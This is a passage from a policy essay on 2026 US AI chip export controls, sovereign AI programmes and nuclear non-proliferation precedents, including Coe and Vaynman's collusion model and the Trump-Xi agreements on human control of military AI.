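Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil had days to react to the November rule, and none refused to cooperate. Malaysia had the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply, and the government later ordered all 117 approved projects not to deal with the seven blacklisted firms.

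On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked parliament how Malaysia could enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", The News International reports. The complaint is fair, because American exporters have to keep records of their customers, so Washington is better placed than Malaysian customs to compile the list. His request also shifts some of the responsibility for past smuggling back to the United States.

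The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept American conditions on American companies, but none that stopped Chinese or other firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade talks, because the condition he accepted concerns chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule controls chips going into its data centres. His position still shows that Malaysia wants to keep both American and Chinese investors.

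Singapore offered the most, and asked for "trusted access" to American technology for its users. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against firms that used Singapore to evade them and could help American officials inspect companies there. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler, and Tham reports that they agreed to work on trusted access. The G7 leaders had asked for much the same in June. Singapore can also offer inspectors and a functioning police force, which are useful to a bureau with few agents abroad.

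The other three countries, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, have said less. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned of higher costs and an advantage for American cloud companies, which can import chips without the licence. Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects. Queiroz (2026), in the Brazilian trade report *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule could delay a supercomputer for the federal government and private data centres that Brazil is encouraging with tax relief.

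President Trump has made bargaining harder. EconoTimes reports that on 20 November he said his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries because China would otherwise end up with them, and promised heavy penalties. He added that he had not yet told his own officials. No rule imposes such a ban, and the administration's official policy is to sell more chips abroad. A government negotiating for "trusted access" cannot be sure which of these positions will last.

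### Sovereign AI, promised and built

Sovereign AI means chips, data centres or models that a state can use without another state's permission. Many governments now have a programme under this name, but they have announced much more than they have built.

| Government | Promised | Built or bought | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each (February 2025) | JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, opened September 2025 | About 24,000 from Nvidia |
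| Britain | Twenty times as much public AI computing by 2030 (January 2025) | Isambard-AI in Bristol, £225 million, opened July 2025 | 5,448 from Nvidia |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing (2024) | C$240 million for Cohere, a Canadian AI company (December 2024) | In a data centre run by CoreWeave, an American firm |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget | Agreement with Nvidia, mostly for private companies (October 2025) | Up to 260,000 from Nvidia |
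| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 (November 2024) | ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, opened January 2025 | 6,128 from Nvidia |
| India | 104 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion (March 2024) | About 38,000 processors for researchers and start-ups by late 2025 | Mostly Nvidia |
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt data-centre campus (May 2025) | American approval for computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips (November 2025) | Nvidia |

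Saudi Arabia's state company Humain got the same approval as the Emirates. Some of the promised totals overstate new public spending. The EU's €20 billion includes private investment that it hopes to attract, and Canada's 2025 budget announced C$926 million for public AI computing, of which C$800 million came from funds the government had already set aside.

The three finished supercomputers in Germany, Britain and Japan together have about 35,600 AI chips, roughly a third as many as one large American cluster had in 2025. Scientists in many fields share the machines. Even if Isambard-AI ran at full speed and did nothing else, it would need about three months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. These supercomputers can train useful models in a national language but are far too small to compete at the frontier.

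All of these systems depend on American chips, so they are only partly sovereign. Installed chips keep working if Washington stops selling new ones, whereas the June order ended access to Anthropic's two models within hours. A country with its own data centre can also run an open model without anyone's permission. It therefore has a few years of independence, until the chips wear out or fall too far behind.

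Japan and South Korea are each funding a project aimed at deeper independence, though a government that tries to avoid depending on the United States can end up depending on China instead. Japan is backing Rapidus, a new company that plans to make very advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027, with technology from IBM and machines from ASML. South Korea is paying for computing power for a group of companies to build models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

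All of the programmes in the table began before June 2026, so the order against Anthropic's models cannot have caused them. The first reactions to the order were statements. Canada's government had received access to Mythos only that month, and Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, calling the ban "a massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial interest in saying so. The order probably made sovereign AI easier to defend in budget debates, much as the refusal of a computer in 1965 helped the sponsors of France's Plan Calcul. Any new money would appear in the 2027 budgets, and data centres built with it would take another year or two.

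### Do the controls backfire?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are self-defeating because they push rivals to adapt, citing DeepSeek's cheap, capable models and the phone that Huawei released in 2023. It also argues that American unpredictability gives friendly countries good reason to diversify their suppliers. In a related warning in 2025, CSIS expected no open rebellion from middle-tier countries, only a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" away from American control, perhaps with a group of them building a modest AI industry of their own.

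DeepSeek is a poor example of adaptation to scarcity. It trained its V3 model on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023 and which matched the H100's total processing performance, so the controls had hardly begun to constrain it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chatham House itself concedes that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

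The argument is stronger on demand. Before 2022 Chinese internet companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia's chips over Huawei's Ascend. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips fell from 95 percent to almost nothing by October 2025. He has an interest in blaming the controls, but Chinese chipmakers' sales also suggest a shift. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, was more than forty times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The controls, along with Beijing's instructions to buy domestic chips, gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality.

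China was already seeking self-reliance before the restrictions, through the 2014 fund and a 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, which set targets for replacing foreign components. These efforts are some evidence that it would have become self-reliant anyway. But governments often miss such targets when foreign products are better and freely available, and China had been missing its targets for chips.

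The controls therefore seem to have increased demand for Chinese chips while the restrictions on chipmaking machines held back supply. Whether that is a good result for Washington depends on how long the second effect lasts and on the period that matters. Suppose that American output of AI computing power doubles every year while China's triples, and that the difference is entirely the fault of the controls. Starting from the twentyfold gap in 2025 output, China would catch up after *t* years:

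20 ÷ 1.5^*t* = 1

*t* = log 20 ÷ log 1.5 ≈ 7.4 years

An official who expects AI to transform military power within three years would accept that bargain, but one who expects the change to take twenty years should worry about it. CSIS makes the same point about friendly countries, whose resentment may be acceptable if superhuman AI is two or three years away and foolish to provoke otherwise. Much of the disagreement over whether restrictions backfire is about how soon AI will matter most, which evidence about Huawei's factories cannot settle.

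There is little evidence that American partners are switching to Chinese chips, and better evidence that they are adopting Chinese models. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The ministry withdrew the statement a day later, a week after Washington had warned that using Ascend chips could break American rules. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, switched from Meta's Llama to the Chinese model Qwen as the base for a new model for Southeast Asian languages. Price and quality probably explain that choice better than resentment does, since Singapore could still buy American chips freely at the time. But countries that build on Chinese models can keep using the versions they have downloaded, so they would now lose less if Washington restricted access to the next American model.

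### The nearest nuclear precedents

Huawei's way of linking hundreds of weak chips most resembles India's PARAM computer, which also joined many ordinary processors. But India was making a few machines for its own scientists and had no large industry to buy them. China has the customers to pay for repeated attempts, and its engineers may need far less time than the two decades India spent developing cryogenic engines.

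China's use of rare earths is closer to Britain's bargaining over Congolese uranium, but Britain gave up that advantage in a single deal in 1948. China can suspend its controls and bring them back, at least until other countries build refineries, which takes years. China is also a rival, so Washington has more reason to end its dependence than it had with Britain.

Smugglers who relabel servers are evading export controls, as Pakistan did when it bought centrifuge parts one at a time. Pakistan had to succeed only once, because a finished enrichment plant keeps producing enriched uranium for decades. But AI chips become outdated quickly, so smugglers have to keep supplying new models. Renting chips abroad has no real nuclear counterpart, since no state could remotely enrich uranium for a weapon in someone else's plant.

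Malaysia and Singapore resemble Japan in 1977, which had obeyed every rule and cited that record to argue for its reprocessing plant. But Japan was a treaty ally that hosted American bases, and the United States had strong reasons to keep it content. Malaysia has no such alliance, and Singapore is a close security partner without a defence treaty. Both must rely mainly on being useful to American business.

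Washington is pressing the Netherlands and Japan, both friendly suppliers, to give up sales, much as it pressed France over the reprocessing plant it had agreed to sell to Pakistan. France could argue that other suppliers might step in. The Dutch company ASML has no competitor for its best machines, so Dutch cooperation matters more to Washington, and the Dutch have more bargaining power than they have used so far.

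Europe's plan for shared gigafactories looks most like Urenco, which also pooled money and spread the political risk. But Urenco's founders had developed their own centrifuges, and within about fifteen years their company was taking business from American enrichment plants. The gigafactories would instead buy chips from Nvidia, and would be among its best customers.

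## What do states get in return for accepting limits?

Most governments never resisted the nuclear order. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and as of 2010 only India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either. Washington threatened only a few of the members, so most must have expected to gain something from signing, or at least to lose little.

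### What the treaty offered

Help with peaceful nuclear technology predates the treaty. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share it, and Congress loosened the McMahon Act the following year so that the United States could. The American programme, Atoms for Peace, supplied research reactors and fuel to some thirty countries and trained their scientists, including more than a thousand from India by 1974. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes and to accept inspections. Article IV of the treaty later made this exchange a general right.

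Future bomb-makers also trained under the programme. Iran's first reactor, a small American one that started up in 1967, ran on weapons-grade uranium. Competition between suppliers added to the danger. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, describes a free market that emerged in the 1950s, contributed to India's bomb and by the 1970s looked likely to help other countries build their own. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller has since argued that civilian reactors also make a secret programme easier to detect and give a government more to lose from sanctions. Both effects are probably real, and which is stronger depends on how closely the supplier monitors the recipient.

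The right to peaceful nuclear energy is of little use to most treaty members, since only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations. The rest mainly get help from the International Atomic Energy Agency in areas such as cancer treatment.

Many of the states that were promised disarmament in Article VI have been disappointed. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, but the two superpowers made most of those cuts because the Cold War ended. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

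The assurance that neighbours will also abstain probably matters more to most governments than either of these. As membership grows, each state can be more confident that its rivals are not building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and each worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, so neither had to rely on trust in Washington. Both countries joined the treaty within seven years.

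Protection went mainly to allies, and both the United States and the Soviet Union offered it (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). States outside the alliances got much weaker promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia signed in Budapest in 1994. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

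Scholars used to choose between two accounts of the treaty. In one, the superpowers formed a cartel and imposed their terms on everyone else. In the other, the states without weapons struck a bargain, giving up the bomb for the benefits above. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, uses a mathematical model to argue that the treaty needed both the cartel and the bargain.

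Suppose thirty states could build a nuclear bomb. Twenty-five would rather nobody had one than everybody did, but would want one if a neighbour got it. The other five want the bomb whatever anyone else does. If nobody stops those five, they will arm, their neighbours will follow, and most of the thirty will end up with weapons they would have preferred to do without.

Suppose that preventing this is worth 40 units a year to each of two superpowers, and that stopping each determined state costs 10 units a year in lost trade, aid and goodwill. Coercing all thirty would cost 300 a year, or 150 for each superpower, far more than the 40 each would gain. A cartel therefore cannot work by force alone. But if twenty-five states stay out willingly because they trust the superpowers to stop the other five, the cost falls to 50. One superpower acting alone would still spend 50 to gain 40, but two sharing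 the cost would spend 25 each and come out 15 ahead.

Each superpower would also like to cheat by letting its allies have the bomb while the other restrains its own. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of 30 but ends the arrangement for good, while complying brings 15 a year. A superpower that expects the arrangement to last more than two years then does better by complying. Each can therefore refuse its allies without fearing that the other will exploit its restraint.

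Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. They test the theory against the negotiating history and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had doubted this.

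The reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF forum liked the model more than its history. Coe and Vaynman say that well into the 1960s each superpower still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. Roehrlich asks how, in that case, the superpowers could have founded the International Atomic Energy Agency together in 1957 and signed a test ban in 1963. Nuti objects that both superpowers ignored proliferation when it suited them. Moscow did not criticize India's 1974 test, for example, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. The model explains well why the arrangement was worth keeping, but it explains less about when each side chose to enforce it.

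### One enforcer, or two that disagree

By these numbers, if one superpower dropped out and costs stayed the same, the remaining enforcer would lose 10 a year and eventually stop. But costs fell when the Soviet Union collapsed, because no rival was left to shelter the spoilers and American financial sanctions became more powerful. If the cost of stopping a state fell from 10 to 7, the total would be 35, and a lone enforcer would still gain 5. This fits the 1990s, when South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all gave up nuclear weapons. But the gain is small, and it would disappear if American power declined or one more state turned out to be a spoiler.

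Open disagreement between the strongest states is worse than the absence of a partner. A spoiler with a powerful protector is harder to stop, and if the cost of stopping each one rose to 20, the total would be 100. The willing states would also start to doubt that anyone would stop the spoilers, and some would become spoilers too. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding. The evidence since then is discouraging. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and in 2025 Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions on Iran. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, describes both countries as spoilers.

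### How Washington won its signatures

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States a larger part than Coe and Vaynman do. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she examines how it persuaded governments to join the treaty around 1970, to extend it indefinitely in 1995, and to accept a later protocol that gave inspectors wider access. She argues that the method depended on how closely a country was tied to the American-led order (discussed in Craig, Amadae and colleagues 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-35*). Close partners such as Japan needed only routine diplomacy. Less closely tied states, such as Indonesia and Egypt, needed rewards or personal appeals from the White House. Hostile states such as Cuba faced coercion, which often failed.

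The treaty's original term ran out in 1995, and many members wanted concessions before they would make it permanent. Indonesia wanted the United States to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States persuaded South Africa not to support that demand. This split the developing countries, and the conference extended the treaty without any legally binding promise from the nuclear-weapon states. The United States signed a test ban the next year, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Gibbons finds little sign that progress on disarmament ever determined whether a state joined. If that is right, the nuclear powers got the other members' restraint without doing one of the main things they had agreed to do in return.

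Her reviewers doubt several parts of this account. Miller sees more coercion in her evidence than Gibbons does, since the United States and Canada hinted to Japan that it might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify. Gibbons accepts the point and suggests that Washington threatens its friends in private and saves public threats for others. Tom Sauer, of the University of Antwerp, counts three American failures among her eleven cases (Indonesia and Egypt in 1995, and Egypt again over the protocol) and questions a fourth. Gibbons attributes Cuba's decision to join in 2002 to fear of an American attack, but Cuba was also short of energy and interested in nuclear power. Michal Onderco, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, credits the European Union with much of the persuasion in 1995.

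Miller also asks why disarmament should matter in the future if it did not matter before. Gibbons replies that frustration has grown, and that a weaker United States will find that frustration harder to overcome. She adds that the treaty needs a powerful backer, though not necessarily the United States.

### The AI export programme

The American AI offer that looks most like Atoms for Peace is the export programme President Trump ordered in July 2025. It promotes complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for uses such as health care and farming. Groups of companies apply together, and those chosen can get government help with loans, insurance and diplomacy. The Commerce Department has since renamed the programme American SI Exports, after the administration's term "super intelligence", and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026)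 describes a new office as the main national gateway for such exports.

American companies have been keen to join. By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, and officials worried about having too few staff, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups. They are led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The groups get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Other federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

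The members are all sellers, however, and the programme requires little of buyers except money. Atoms for Peace gave a government something it could not easily get elsewhere, in return for a promise and inspections. A country that buys an American AI package does not promise to forgo anything, and a country that wants to build its own frontier model gets no compensation for holding back. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme may simply approve deals industry would pursue anyway, and they want the administration to use it as a tool of foreign policy.

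The AI market also resembles the competitive nuclear market that Gheorghe describes more than the cartel that replaced it. China offers open models that buyers can download for free. An American seller that attached strict conditions would lose customers to these models, much as a strict reactor supplier in the 1960s could have lost a sale to Canada or France.

Washington's arrangements with governments come with clearer duties. In December 2025 the State Department set up Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel are members, and India joined in early 2026. The department expanded the group in June (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026) and in August started a scheme to speed trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*,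 2026). In November the United States and eight other governments agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to the Financial Times, as cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). These duties are closer to CoCom's than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, because members agree to keep technology from a rival rather than to give it up themselves. Membership does not guarantee supply. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration but is still one of the five countries that need licences under the November chip rule.

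### Access and protection

An ally that cannot build a frontier model may settle for using someone else's. Canada's government and the European Union's cybersecurity agency both negotiated access to Mythos, and Singapore is asking for something broader. A company or an official can withdraw such access at short notice, and the customer has no treaty to appeal to.

Nuclear suppliers also had trouble making their promises credible, and they partly solved the problem. The United States broke its promise to supply fuel for India's Tarapur station, but later committed itself for thirty years in its reprocessing agreement with Japan. A similar agreement for AI might promise a government access to the same models as American institutions for a fixed period, in return for security checks on users. That would give an ally less reason to pay for a national model, although it would still depend on Washington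 to keep its word.

That dependence is the main weakness of any such offer. Bell and Tretter attribute much of America's success against proliferation to bipartisan agreement, which made its promises last longer than one president. American AI policy has not been that stable. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months and the June order after eighteen days. A finance minister deciding whether to cancel a sovereign AI project would be right to put little weight on a promise of access made today.

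States that accept limits on AI could get protection against AI-enabled attack in return, much as the nuclear umbrella protects some states that forgo nuclear weapons. Parts of this protection already exist. NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, and the United States said the same about its treaty with Japan in 2019. But a nuclear guarantee works by deterring a government that the protector can identify and punish. Criminals are harder to identify, and small attacks rarely justify a war. When Iranian hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's guarantee and decided against it. The United States sent specialists and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

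Practical help may therefore be worth more than threats. An ally would benefit most from early warning of software flaws and access to the strongest models to fix them before attackers find them. Offering this would also help the United States, since a repaired flaw protects American users of the same software. American officials have mostly described protection differently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That lead protects an ally only if the ally can use the laboratories' models.

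### What Trump and Xi agreed

In Coe and Vaynman's model, willing states forgo nuclear weapons because the two strongest powers restrain the rest. The United States and China began serious talks about AI in 2026. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting serious incidents and to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

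The presidents held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people must be involved in every military decision made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This went further than the agreement between President Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo Finance is an aggregator and gives no terms. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the military rule will work.

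The agreement limits how two armed forces use AI but does not restrict who else may have it. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules against China. Bessent saw no conflict, because he thought the military rule had nothing to do with competition. He may be right, since Washington and Moscow signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. But China and the United States are competing to supply the world with AI, whereas Washington and Moscow were not competing to sell finished bombs to third countries. Chinese companies win customers by publishing models that nobody can take back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

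### Restraint first, or no agreement

Some 2026 proposals call for Washington to show restraint first so that its rivals feel safer and respond in kind. The Quincy brief applies this idea to nuclear weapons and recommends talks with Russia and China to cap arsenals at parity. In AI, restraint might mean fewer chip controls, a promise not to seek a decisive lead, or a pledge not to use AI to hunt for another country's missile submarines. Chinese leaders who fear that AI will let the United States disarm them have a strong reason to race, and a believable pledge would weaken that reason.

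Restraint of this kind has worked. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did, and the test ban treaty followed within two months. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar cuts eight days later. It has also failed badly. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention against them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, but they can't easily tell a germ laboratory from a vaccine plant.

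Activity in a data centre, like work in a laboratory, is harder to detect than a weapons test. This is a large part of the case against AI arms control made by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that has long been sceptical of arms control treaties. Sceptics expect open societies to keep their promises and closed ones to cheat, so an agreement nobody can verify would restrain only one side. They can also point to the treaty that banned medium-range missiles in Europe. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it, and in 2019 the United States left. China, which was never a party, had meanwhile built hundreds of such missiles.

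The objection is strong against limits on training or on what an army does on its own computers, but much weaker against a limit on publishing weights. Both governments could agree to stop their companies from releasing any model that can complete a simulated network attack more than half the time. Each could download and test the other's published models, as British and American institutes already do with Chinese ones, so a violation would be obvious within days. The rule would also keep a dangerous capability from third parties whom neither government controls, roughly as the superpowers did with the bomb.

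It would hurt China more than the United States, however, because the strongest open models are Chinese and American companies already keep their best weights private. Beijing would want something in return. Advanced chips are the obvious offer, but Bessent says that the H200 is still the best chip China can buy and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Beijing might value a better chip more, but selling it would undo much of what American controls have been meant to achieve since 2022.
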